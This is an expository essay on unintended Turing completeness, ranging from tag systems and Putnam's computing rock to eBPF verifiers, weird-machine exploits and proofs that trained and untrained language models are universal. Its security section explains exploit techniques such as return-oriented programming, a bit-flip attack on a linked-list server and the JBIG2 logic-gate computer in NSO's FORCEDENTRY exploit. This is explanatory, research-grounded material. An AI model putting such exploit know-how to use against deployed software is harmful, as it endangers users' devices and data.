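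This also improved the known speed of other systems, without any change to the systems themselves. Siegelmann and Margenstern had designed a neural network with nine neurons that simulates tag systems, and had warned that their result proved the network universal but not efficient. Once tag systems were known to be fast, it followed that the network was too. A proof gives only an upper limit on a system's slowdown, just as a demonstration gives only an upper limit on the time a task needs.

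The faster encoding also gives a stronger reply to the finite-memory objection. Neary and Woods used it to show that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, even a huge number of processors working in parallel can't cut the prediction time to a power of log t. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* adds that the P-completeness result holds for bounded starting rows. So even if halting is decidable on a finite row, there is probably no quick way to learn what the row will do.

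Some universal systems remain extremely slow. The parsing library Lexy is universal because it can simulate a machine with two unlimited counters, which is itself universal. With the methods Neary and Woods survey, such a machine simulates a Turing machine with a doubly exponential slowdown. Ignoring constants, ten steps could become 2 to the power 2¹⁰ steps, a number with 309 digits.

### The Turing tar-pit

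Even a fast universal system may be very hard to program. In a list of epigrams, Perlis (1982) warned programmers about "the Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". In the same article, he compared a Turing machine to Hillary's ascent of Everest and a modern computer to a Hilton hotel on the summit, a remark quoted in Esolang's *Turing tarpit*.

A universal system's programmability is how easily a user can find the input that makes it do a given task. *Fun at the Turing tar pit* (2008) defines a tar pit as a universal system without straightforward versions of everyday tools such as arithmetic, variables, loops and functions. It lists C++ templates, the typesetting language TeX and shell scripts as tar pits that people use for real work, and attributes this partly to psychology. Writing a loop in templates feels like an achievement, as it wouldn't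 in an ordinary language, so programmers come to enjoy the difficulty and defend the tool.

Universality guarantees that a suitable input exists, but finding it may take a year, as it did for running Doom in TypeScript's type system. Patience and better tools can make the search easier, just as a better encoding can reduce running time. The developers who generated their PowerPoint slides with code avoided most of the manual work, but clicking through the slides was no faster.

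### The rock that computes everything

The most radical objection concerns the encoding. Imagine a rock warming in the morning sun:

| Time | 8:00 | 8:01 | 8:02 | 8:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10° | 11° | 12° | 13° |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these labels, the rock has gone through the same states as a circuit that keeps switching between 0 and 1. With the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, it would have matched a different machine. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised this into a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. This version of the proof covers machines without input or output. It requires only that the system be in a different physical state at each moment, so that there is always a new state to label. John Searle claimed similarly, but in less detail, that a wall could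 be running the word processor WordStar.

If Putnam's argument is right, saying that a particular system computes means nothing. He used it against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program, but it is just as much a problem for universality proofs.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the labels describe only what happened on one occasion. A real implementation must also make the right transition whenever it is in a given state, including states it never reached on that occasion. The rock went from 10° to 11° because the sun was rising, but at 10° in the evening it would have cooled.

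Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument by supposing that the object contains a reliable clock and a dial that can be set to any number. The clock makes each transition dependable, and different settings of the dial supply states for the parts of the program that didn't run. Such an object implements every automaton that takes no input, and Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to be interesting.

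It is harder to show that an object implements a machine that takes input, because the object must respond correctly even to inputs it never received. An object that records all its inputs can still qualify if its outputs are right. Chalmers imagines a machine that tests whether each number it receives is prime, then prints 0 whatever the result. A device that always prints 0, with a dial and a record of its inputs, would count as implementing that machine.

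To exclude this, Chalmers requires a system's state to consist of separate parts that can vary independently, like the cells of a tape, with each part depending on the others as the program specifies. Cheating is then possible only if every part records the previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step and are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps. No physical object could sustain this growth. Chalmers still considers it a flaw that his definition would admit such an object, and he leaves the fix to future work.

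The dispute continues over a narrower claim. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the claim that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this claim to argue that if computation alone produced consciousness, rocks would be conscious. Whether or not that argument succeeds, the claim doesn't help establish a capability, because a capability depends on what a system would do with other inputs, and a sequence of states from one run doesn't include that.

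### Fixing the encoding in advance

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers what it would take to use a waterfall to play chess. One procedure would have to turn a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another would have to read a good move from the final state. These procedures would almost certainly have to work out the move themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program, with similar running time and memory, that doesn't. This suggests testing a supposed computer by removing it and seeing whether the remaining procedure performs any worse.

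Complexity theorists had already faced this difficulty when they defined P-completeness. To show that a problem is among the hardest in its class, they translate every other problem in the class into it. If the translator may use polynomial time, it can solve the problem it is translating, and every problem in the class becomes "hardest". They therefore limit the translator, usually to working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Neary and Woods say that encodings this simple are enough for all the polynomial-time machines in their survey, including some that simulate Rule 110.

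An encoding also has to be chosen before the result is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack Copeland objected that Putnam chooses the computation first and then divides the rock's history to match it. Wolpert and Korbel (*What does it mean for a system to compute?*, 2025) observe that the designers of an ordinary computer decide how to read its states before it starts. Without such a decision, the same physical system can often count as performing infinitely many computations.

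A good working rule is to fix the encoding before choosing the program and its data, and to keep the encoding too simple to do the computation. Suppose a cellular automaton only shifts every cell one place to the left. An unrestricted encoder could run a program and write out every configuration along the row, and the shift would then move them past a window one by one. The rule excludes this case because the encoder did all the computation. According to a review that Cotler and colleagues quote, a published definition of universality for cellular automata had a flaw of this kind, which let very simple automata qualify.

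The rule matters for neural networks as well as rocks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping is completely unconstrained. Anyone who uses a learned encoding to show that a language model is universal therefore has to show how much of the computation the encoding performs.

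### When a person has to click

A person who keeps a demonstration going may also be doing part of the computation. One way to find out is to imagine replacing the person with a timer that repeats the same actions without looking at the screen.

PowerPoint machines that need clicks on one fixed spot pass this test, and so does the Rule 110 page if its user only alternates between Tab and Space. In these cases the person supplies regular input that carries no information about the program or its data. An ordinary processor also depends on a clock signal from outside its logic circuits. Strictly speaking, the universal system is PowerPoint plus a timer, given the usual assumption of unlimited memory.

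The player in de Wynter's Civilization machine has to look up each move, so a timer could not replace them. This is the kind of help that mooninaut's comparison with pencil and paper was about. A page that highlights the boxes its user should tick is an intermediate case. The style sheet works out each new row, but the user has to read it and copy it back into the page, so the example shows only that the style sheet can do one update on its own.

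### Showing that a system can't do something

A single construction proves that a system is universal, but failure to find one doesn't rule universality out. Kennedy and Pierce's conjecture about Java stood until Grigore refuted it, tag systems seemed exponentially slow for some forty years, and Mitropoulos had expected that Doom couldn't be run in TypeScript's types.

Proving a limit is usually much harder, because it means ruling out every possible input. Neary and Woods's survey illustrates this with a chart of Turing machines by number of states and symbols. Somebody has built a universal machine for each of the larger sizes, and researchers have proved halting decidable for every machine of the smallest sizes, such as two states and two symbols. For the sizes in between, nobody had a proof either way in 2011. Some machines of these sizes carry out the arithmetic of the 3x + 1 problem,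 a famous problem in mathematics, so settling their behaviour could mean solving it.

Proofs of a limit also depend on exact definitions. Claude Shannon argued that no machine with only one state could be universal, but others found that he had defined universality too strictly for the proof to be general. A later proof established the result for standard machines, but Philip Hooper built a universal machine with one state and four tapes. Several of the limits in the survey are proved only for machines that halt when they finish, so they don't apply to the smallest machines that simulate Rule 110, which never halt.

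### Languages and checkers that guarantee an end

Some designers avoid the difficulty by making the language total, which means that every program in it halts. A common method is to let a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. A function that adds up a list, for example, may call itself on the list without its first item, so a list of five items runs out after five such calls. The rules of the language guarantee that every program halts, so nobody needs to check programs one at a time. However, some computations become impossible. For instance, an interpreter for Karper's language FOR can't be written in FOR.

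A guaranteed end can still be a very long way off. Dhall, a language for configuration files, is total, but a commenter in the discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* pointed out that it can compute the Ackermann function:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

Every call to the Ackermann function A(m, n) eventually finishes, because each recursive call either reduces m or keeps m the same and reduces n. But A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, and one commenter said that evaluating a configuration file that computes A(10, 10) would take longer than the sun will last. Another replied that guaranteed termination at least makes it possible to prove other things about a program, even if the proofs are too laborious in practice. Both points are fair, but a time limit is a better safeguard against programs that take too long.

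Linux takes a different approach with eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An endless loop there could freeze the whole computer. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier checks that it uses memory safely and terminates on every input, as *Keel* (2026) explains. Like the Java compiler in Karper's example, the verifier has to reject some programs that meet its requirements.

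*Keel* attributes some of these rejections to the verifier ignoring relations between values. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, y is 10 − x, and a program uses x + y to choose from a list with positions 0 to 10. The sum is always 10, so the program is safe. But a verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of x and y, each 0 to 10, has to allow for a sum of 20, which is past the end of the list.

In newer projects, the programmer can supply a proof for such cases, and the kernel checks it. *BeePL* (2025), a language for kernel extensions, puts the restrictions back into the language itself. It allows only restricted loops and no arbitrary recursion.

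All these guarantees assume the software enforcing them is correct. A proof about a language's rules covers a running system only if the compiler or verifier follows those rules and the processor executes the result faithfully. *BeePL* notes that some work to make the eBPF verifier more reliable improves its analysis of number ranges but leaves out memory safety and termination. *Keel* formally describes the kernel's proof checker and reports 13 previously unknown bugs found while writing that description. Some of them could make the kernel accept unsafe programs, and *Keel* shows that an attacker could use them to forge a proof that passes the check.

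## Unintended computation in attacks on deployed software

Unlike people who run Doom in a type checker for fun, attackers look for unintended computation to get something, such as a stored secret or control of a phone. Successful attacks show what deployed software can be made to do, but they usually combine computation that the software performs as designed with a fault that bypasses the software's own rules.

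### Exploits as programs

An exploit is input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something it is supposed to prevent. In *Exploit Programming* (2011), Bratus, Locasto and colleagues argue that writing an exploit is a kind of programming. The attacker finds small effects that crafted input reliably has on the target, such as changing one number in memory. Each effect serves as an instruction, and the attacker arranges the input so that the instructions run in a useful order. Bratus and colleagues call the unintended computer that runs such a program a weird machine.

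They compare a working exploit to a constructive proof, which shows that something exists by producing it. The exploit proves that the target can perform a computation its designers thought impossible. Other hackers check the exploit and borrow its techniques, much as mathematicians do with proofs.

Such beliefs can also go out of date. Bratus and colleagues recall the "Good Times" hoax, which warned people that just reading a certain email would harm them. Experts laughed, because email was plain text, which couldn't take over a mail program. A few years later, mail programs could run code in messages, and experts were advising people not to open suspicious emails.

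### One flipped bit

The idea of a weird machine was informal until Dullien defined it exactly in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). Because real computers have finite memory, he treats the program the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, with a rule for which state follows each input. The developer's actual code makes a general-purpose processor imitate that machine. But the processor's memory can also be in many configurations that don't correspond to any state of the intended machine or to a normal step between two states, and Dullien calls these configurations weird states.

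A programming mistake or hardware error can put the processor into a weird state, one that the software's designers didn't intend. The software then keeps applying its usual steps to memory contents that those steps weren't designed to handle, which creates a "weird machine". The attacker controls which steps run, and in what order, by choosing the inputs. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that makes the weird machine break one of the intended machine's security rules.

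Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server then deletes the pair. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords, and an attacker should not be able to do better than guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server once and flip any single bit of its memory outside a few protected cells. Whether the flip helps the attacker depends on how the programmer stored the pairs.

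One version of the server uses a linked list, in which each record has a third cell giving the location of the next record. If the attacker flips the right bit in one of these links, it points one cell too far, and the server reads the next record out of step:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contents | attacker's password | attacker's secret | link | victim's password | victim's secret |
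| How the server reads it | skipped | password | secret | link | not part of this record |

The attacker sends the number from cell 2, which the server now accepts as a password. The server outputs the contents of cell 3, then marks the record as free space by writing a new location into cell 4. The server treats cell 4 as the record's link, but it holds the victim's password, which is now overwritten with a location the attacker can predict, 12 in Dullien's example. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

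The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, without links. Dullien goes through the changes a single flip can make and shows that an attacker who couldn't make the flip could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra requests. Even if all 10,000 were password guesses, the chance that one of them was right would be only about 1 in 430,000.

Both versions implement the same intended machine, so the difference in safety comes entirely from the choice of data structure. The attack on the linked list took two requests after the flip and required far less than universal computation.

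Dullien's framework also helps explain why experts often misjudge flaws as harmless. A flaw gives the attacker a computer that nobody has programmed before, with instructions that people have to discover by experiment. To prove the flaw harmless, someone has to show that no program for that computer can do harm. Many experts believed certain flaws in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache were unexploitable until other people exploited them.

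### Code that was already there

Traditional attacks placed the attacker's own code in memory and made the processor run it. Makers of processors and operating systems responded by allowing any part of memory to be writable or executable, but never both. Attackers could still misuse functions already in memory, particularly those in the standard C library. According to *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007), people considered this a much weaker attack because the attacker could apparently only call one function after another, without branching, and because the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions.

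Shacham showed that neither limit holds. He used fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, instead of whole functions. At a return, the processor reads the address of the next instruction from an area of memory called the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can string fragments together. Some fragments move data, some do arithmetic, and some use a value to determine which fragment runs next. Together they allow arbitrary computation without any new code. Shacham called this return-oriented programming.

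Shacham found thousands of usable fragments in one version of the C library, including some that the compiler had produced only by accident. Instructions for x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without gaps. He compares them to English written without spaces, where a reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" in "address", or "head" in "the address".

*Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, extends the technique to SPARC processors, whose instructions all have the same length, so it doesn't depend on variable-length instructions. The paper concludes that keeping malicious code out of a program is not enough to prevent malicious computation.

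Roemer and colleagues concede that on most systems, attackers could use a little borrowed code to lift the memory restriction and then run their own code. Turing completeness without new code was therefore useful in practice only where attackers could not lift the restriction, as on one model of voting machine and the iPhones of the time.

Roemer and colleagues recommended control-flow integrity, a defence that stops attackers from diverting a program from its permitted paths. But Dullien points out that his linked-list server never leaves those paths during the attack, which changes only the data.

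### Computing with page faults

A processor can compute even without running ordinary instructions. When a program uses a memory address, the processor translates it using tables. If it can't complete the translation, it raises a page fault and uses other tables to determine what to do next. In 2013, Julian Bangert and colleagues showed that suitably arranged tables can make these faults carry out any computation. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes the result as a single-instruction computer, which makes it similar to Dolan's `mov` machine.

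Operating systems normally reserve these tables for themselves, so the page-fault machine is not a way to break into a computer. It matters to people who inspect a system for malicious code, because they might find only tables. In *Adventures with weird machines thirty years after "Reflections on Trusting Trust"*, a talk about his work with Bangert, Bratus argues that some tables are effectively code.

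### FORCEDENTRY: a computer inside a picture

In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured an exploit that had targeted a Saudi activist's iPhone. It came from NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments, and arrived through Apple's iMessage without the victim having to tap anything. Beer and Groß (2021), who analysed it for Google's Project Zero, ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen. Apple fixed the flaw, known as FORCEDENTRY, that September.

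The message contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans. JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of a letter's shape and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears. It can then correct each copy, pixel by pixel, with a logical operation. XOR, for example, flips a pixel wherever the correction contains a 1:

| | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Reused copy | 1 1 0 0 |
| Correction | 0 1 0 1 |
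| Result | 1 0 0 1 |

JBIG2 also offers AND, OR and XNOR, which are logic gates in digital electronics, and its corrections can use pixels already on the page. An AND followed by an XOR with 1 makes a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, so a list of drawing commands can act as a circuit that stores its data in pixels.

In a correctly working decoder, such a circuit could affect only the picture. This decoder had an integer overflow bug. When it added up the number of shapes it needed, the total was too large for the space reserved for it and wrapped round to a small number, so the decoder set aside too little memory. NSO used the resulting memory corruption to make the decoder treat the page as far larger than it was, which let drawing commands read and change memory outside the picture.

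The attackers still had to work out where things were in that memory. Attacks on web browsers can calculate this in JavaScript, but a JBIG2 image can't contain scripts. NSO instead used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and prepared the next stage of the attack.

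The gates were part of the image format and worked as specified. The fault let them operate on the rest of the decoder's memory, and without it the circuit could only have drawn a picture. NSO would have needed another way to calculate if the format had not included the gates.

Beer and Groß describe a circuit that runs in a single pass through the commands. Because its length is fixed, it handles a fixed amount of data and always finishes, so it lacks the open-ended repetition that Turing completeness requires. Their statement that the gates can compute any computable function therefore needs qualification. On their account, the most famous weird machine used in a real attack didn't need to be Turing complete.

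The next stage escaped the restricted environment in which the decoder ran, using only logic bugs (Beer and Groß, 2022). NSO also did not always need a weird machine in the image format. In 2023 it attacked iPhones with an image in another format, WebP. Beer expected to find another computer made of image operations and wrote a program to look for one, but found that the image only triggered a memory fault (Beer, 2025, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*).

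### A flaw in Minsky's universal machine

In 1967 Marvin Minsky published a simple universal Turing machine. Its tape contains a description of the machine to be simulated and, in a separate region, that machine's data. Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*, treats the description as a trusted program and the data as untrusted input, and finds that whoever supplies the input can take control of the universal machine.

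The data should consist only of 0s and 1s. Minsky's machine temporarily changes some of these into As and Bs to keep its place, and it uses X and Y as separators. If the data already contains these letters in the right pattern, the machine loses its place and begins to read the data as a program. In Johnson's example, the machine starts by simulating a binary counter, but after two cycles it is running a program from the data that erases the stranger's input.

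Johnson's attack relies partly on a shortcut in Minsky's diagram of the machine. Minsky left out the most common kind of rule and told readers to assume it. The machine needs about 70 of these rules, but the shortcut supplies roughly twice as many, and the attack uses nearly 30 of the unnecessary ones.

Johnson says the flaw has no real-world implications, but suggests it may reflect a general tendency in computers, since the machine is too simple for complexity to fully explain the flaw. One example is weak evidence for that, especially since Minsky wasn't trying to build a secure machine. But the example shows that an attacker can gain control without gaining computing power, because Minsky's machine was already universal by design and the attack only changes who chooses the program.

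### Is a secure connection a computer?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects much of the internet by encrypting connections to websites. When a connection opens, the two sides perform a handshake, in which they check certificates and agree on how to encrypt the connection. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, August 2026) argues that the features of this handshake are enough for arbitrary computation. Comparisons and counters provide arithmetic, checks provide choices, stored session data serves as memory, and repeated handshakes provide a loop.

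Their claim of Turing completeness remains unproved. They acknowledge that their proofs are sketches and don't encode a particular Turing machine. This gap is serious because a vending machine also stores a number, does arithmetic, branches and loops, and it isn't universal. In their two demonstration programs, the supposed tape is a small record attached to a connection, and they don't show how it could grow or how someone could feed it a program.

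The demonstrations work. One program is a server that checks the encryption strength when a connection opens and remembers the result. If the two sides later renegotiate weaker encryption, the server doesn't check again and keeps sending confidential data. The other program repeats the check whenever it reads data, and it detected the change.

Collins and colleagues acknowledge the limits here too. They wrote the vulnerable server themselves and used a version of the OpenSSL library that no longer receives security updates. They argue from documentation that the attack would fail with Google's BoringSSL library, but didn't test this. They also didn't evaluate TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, which removed this kind of renegotiation. The server is vulnerable because it relies on an out-of-date yes-or-no answer, which has nothing to do with universality.

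### Keeping input simple

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to preventing weird machines by limiting how complicated input can be. *What are Weird Machines?*, a page at Dartmouth College, describes LangSec's aim as eliminating broad classes of input-related bugs and the weird machines they create. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, two of Bratus's co-authors, began formalising the approach in 2009.

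LangSec researchers treat the set of valid inputs as a language and the code that reads them as a recogniser for it. Some languages need more powerful recognisers than others. A program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language, such as dates written as eight digits. Brackets nested to any depth form a context-free language, and recognising them requires a stack. Other languages need a full Turing machine, and there are some that no program can always recognise correctly. The researchers advise keeping input formats regular or context-free and using a recogniser that matches the format exactly. For Minsky's machine, this would mean rejecting any data that contains a symbol other than 0 or 1, which is also Johnson's first suggestion.

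Simple formats also make it easier to check that two programs interpret input the same way. If a security filter interprets a message differently from the program it protects, it may let through something dangerous. For regular languages, a program can always determine whether two recognisers accept the same inputs, but for context-free languages in general this is undecidable. Bratus and colleagues use this kind of limit to challenge Postel's principle, an old internet maxim that software should be liberal in what it accepts.

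Applying LangSec would have prevented part of the FORCEDENTRY attack. NSO could not have built logic gates from JBIG2 if the format's logical operations had been unable to read their own results. But the integer overflow could still have damaged memory, and the WebP attack shows that NSO could attack a device without building gates in the image. Apple responded by reducing what a message could reach. A file labelled as a GIF could previously reach more than 20 image decoders. In iOS 15, released that September, Apple moved all GIF decoding into a more tightly confined part of the system. The following month, an update to iOS 14 restricted the formats that such a file could reach.

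### Does universality matter for security?

Dullien thinks security researchers have paid too much attention to Turing completeness. In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, he argues that exploitation depends on which states an attacker can reach. An attacker typically wants to do arithmetic and to read and write any part of memory, and a proof of Turing completeness guarantees only the arithmetic. He also objects to calling any surprising computation a weird machine. By his definition, a style sheet running Rule 110 isn't one, because the browser is working as intended.

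Commenters in the discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* made a similar argument about everyday software. JavaScript is universal by design, yet browsers confine it quite successfully. One commenter thought it much easier to write a secure interpreter for Brainfuck, a universal language that can only read and write text, than a secure program for unpacking ZIP files.

Systems much weaker than Turing-complete ones can also do harm. A small ZIP file can expand until it fills a disk. A short document in XML, a format for structured data, can expand enormously by defining a piece of text as several copies of another, which is itself several copies of a third, and so on, much like Veldhuizen's C++ template. Limits on time and memory protect against these files and also stop a universal program that would run forever.

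*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* gives the strongest argument that unintended computation matters in attacks. Many flaws would be hard to exploit blindly, but a program hidden in the input can examine its surroundings and calculate what to do, as FORCEDENTRY did. A commenter added that a weird machine often runs inside a program that already has access to sensitive data and the internet, so it may not need to escape that program.

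These are good reasons to worry about unintended computation, but neither depends on universality. NSO's circuit could search memory without open-ended repetition, and a bug gave it the access it needed. A security researcher in the same discussion wrote that someone could probably make a PDF reader run programs written in a small universal language, but they would still have to show that the computation could break one of the PDF reader's security guarantees.

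## Universal computation in trained and untrained language models

Researchers have proved several times that language models are Turing complete. The proofs differ in what they assume about the model and the software that runs it, and a 2026 result extends to untrained models.

### Text as memory

Given a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. In autoregressive decoding, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again on the longer string. The choice is usually partly random, but when the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

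The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change while it produces text. One step can therefore influence a later one only through the tokens it produces, so the text acts as a kind of memory. A model uses this memory when it writes a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate results before its answer.

A language model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, so it can't be universal without additional memory.

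### Earlier proofs and what they assumed

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, are Turing complete. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) restate the theorem with its conditions. The transformer must produce intermediate steps and have access to each token's position. Its main operation, attention, combines information from different tokens, and the theorem assumes a simplified form that averages only the highest-scoring ones. According to *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), the proof also requires numbers of unlimited precision and a window that grows at every step.

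William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer using a chain of thought can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, with less numerical precision than earlier proofs required. The number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but the context window still has to hold the whole text.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) moves the program from the weights into the prompt. It proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. It makes the same assumptions as Merrill and Sabharwal about the context window and precision.

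All three results concern transformers that the researchers designed on paper. Schuurmans instead connected an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and used the two to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. However, separate software had to interpret the model's output and manage the memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) concede that this weakens the result, because the software did some of the computing. They replaced the software with a small change to the decoding loop and repeated the demonstration with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

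### A computer made of two-symbol rules

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses the same loop. In ordinary decoding, the model loses the beginning of any text longer than its window. In the paper's version, the window starts at the beginning of the text and moves along it, while each new output is added to the end. The model therefore eventually reaches every part of the text, however long it is.

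This is almost exactly how a Lag system works. Lag systems, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963, are relatives of tag systems. At each step, the Lag system used here reads the first two symbols of its string, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol.

To simulate a Turing machine, the string has to record where the machine's head is and be able to move it. Schuurmans and colleagues show how to do this with a mark, written here as an asterisk. Each symbol goes to the end of the string in turn. It gains the mark if the symbol to its right has it, and otherwise ends up unmarked:

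| Step | String | First two symbols | Added to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c* d | a b | a |
| 1 | b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| 2 | c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| 3 | d a b* c | | |

The mark has moved from c to b, one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder, because a rule can compare a symbol only with its right-hand neighbour, so information travels leftward. The 2024 construction sends signals round the string many times until one stops on the correct symbol. In a string of n symbols, simulating a left move takes 2n steps and simulating a right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400.

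Most rules add one symbol for each one they delete, so the string stays the same length. If every rule did this, a Lag system could simulate only Turing machines that stay within the space of their input, so it would not be universal. A few rules therefore add two symbols, which makes room for a new blank cell when the simulated head moves past the end of the tape.

Lewandowski and colleagues translate the universal machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, a state and a signal for moving the head. Only 14 of the rules add two symbols. The 2024 version needed 2,027 rules and 262 symbols.

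### A prompt that makes Llama 4 follow every rule

The Lag system can run forever, but there are only 1,857 cases to check. At each step, the model receives a system prompt (fixed instructions) followed by two symbols. If it gives the right output for every pair that has a rule, it will be right at every step of any computation, because each step is one of those cases.

The researchers did this with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Their system prompt contains every rule, with each symbol written as two tokens. They found the prompt by automated trial and error, using feedback about the rules the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, the model executed all 1,857 rules correctly at temperature zero with fixed random seeds. They had earlier obtained the same result with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders can no longer check it because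 that model has been deprecated.

Llama 4 only has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy out the answer, which requires no understanding of Turing machines. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model, which is far simpler and predicts each token from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine in the same loop.

### Untrained models and a learned codebook

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers, so it can't follow instructions in English. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore gave their untrained models no system prompt. Instead, they trained two separate networks, an encoder and a decoder, to serve as a codebook. The encoder turns each Lag symbol into a list of numbers, which is the random model's input. The software rounds the model's output to the nearest entry in the codebook, and the decoder turns that entry back into a symbol. Training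 changes the codebook but not the random model.

They tried this with three kinds of model: an attention network, a recurrent network, which carries a state from one symbol to the next, and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. They ran each kind from 30 random starting points. When the lists had 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that made the model follow all 1,857 rules. Runs could take up to 20,000 training steps, but some needed only about 1,000. Smaller models often failed, and the minimum size depended on the kind of model.

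These runs support a 2024 conjecture by Schuurmans and colleagues that almost every randomly initialised language model is already a universal computer. They don't prove it, because they cover only 90 small models.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model more programmable, because people can then direct its computation in ordinary language, but doesn't increase what the model can compute. Schuurmans (2025) made a similar point in the talk *Language Models and Computation*, describing language as a new way to elicit behaviour that doesn't change the limits of computation.

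They also argue that if a model is universal, every computable behaviour has a prompt that produces it, so a failure to obtain the behaviour can in principle be blamed on the prompt. They apply this to papers from 2023 to 2025 that reported that language models could not plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes, and conclude that such failures are not evidence of an inherent computational limit.

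### How much of the work the codebook does

A learned codebook raises the same worry as the labels on Putnam's rock, that the encoding may be doing the computing. This codebook passes the main test because the researchers train it before anyone chooses a program or its data, so it can't contain the program's result. It then translates 249 symbols one at a time, in the same way for every program.

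The codebook may contain much of the rule table. In the Llama 4 demonstration, the rules are in the prompt. In the untrained models, they must be in the codebook, the random weights, or both. By a rough estimate, the codebook has room for them. Including a marker for stopping, it has 250 entries of 64 numbers each, or 16,000 numbers. Naming one of 249 symbols takes just under 8 bits, so the outputs of all the rules take at most about 15,000 bits. They probably need far fewer, since the rules follow a few simple patterns.

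Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, measured how much a similar codebook can store. They froze the inner layers of random transformers and trained only the embeddings, the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back. A transformer trained this way to memorise a random table of 262,144 entries stored 0.41 bits per trained number. At that rate, the 16,000 numbers in the codebook could hold about 6,600 bits. The networks and tasks differ, so this is only an indication, but it suggests a large share of the rule table could fit.

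The random model still has to combine symbols, because the rules depend on pairs and the codebook handles each symbol separately. Zhong and Andreas found that random transformers can do more than this. With 1,024 numbers per token, theirs scored 100% on four tasks, including ten-digit addition. Another of the four tasks was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. Zhong and Andreas tested the model on pairs they had left out of training, so the embeddings could not simply have memorised the answers. With only 16 numbers per token, accuracy on that task fell to 1.3%.

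Lewandowski and colleagues did not hold back any rules in this way. They didn't need to, since their proof only requires all 1,857 rules to work, but without held-back rules it is hard to tell what the random model contributes. The failure of smaller models doesn't settle the question, because a single setting controls both the size of the model and the length of the codebook entries. A useful further test would be to replace the random model with a very simple fixed formula for combining two lists of numbers. Since three quite different kinds of network worked, a formula might too.

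In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a random network with one layer of attention can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt, which consists of lists of numbers instead of words. They build the prompt from sample values of the function. The network estimates the function between these samples by averaging their values, giving more weight to samples near the point in question.

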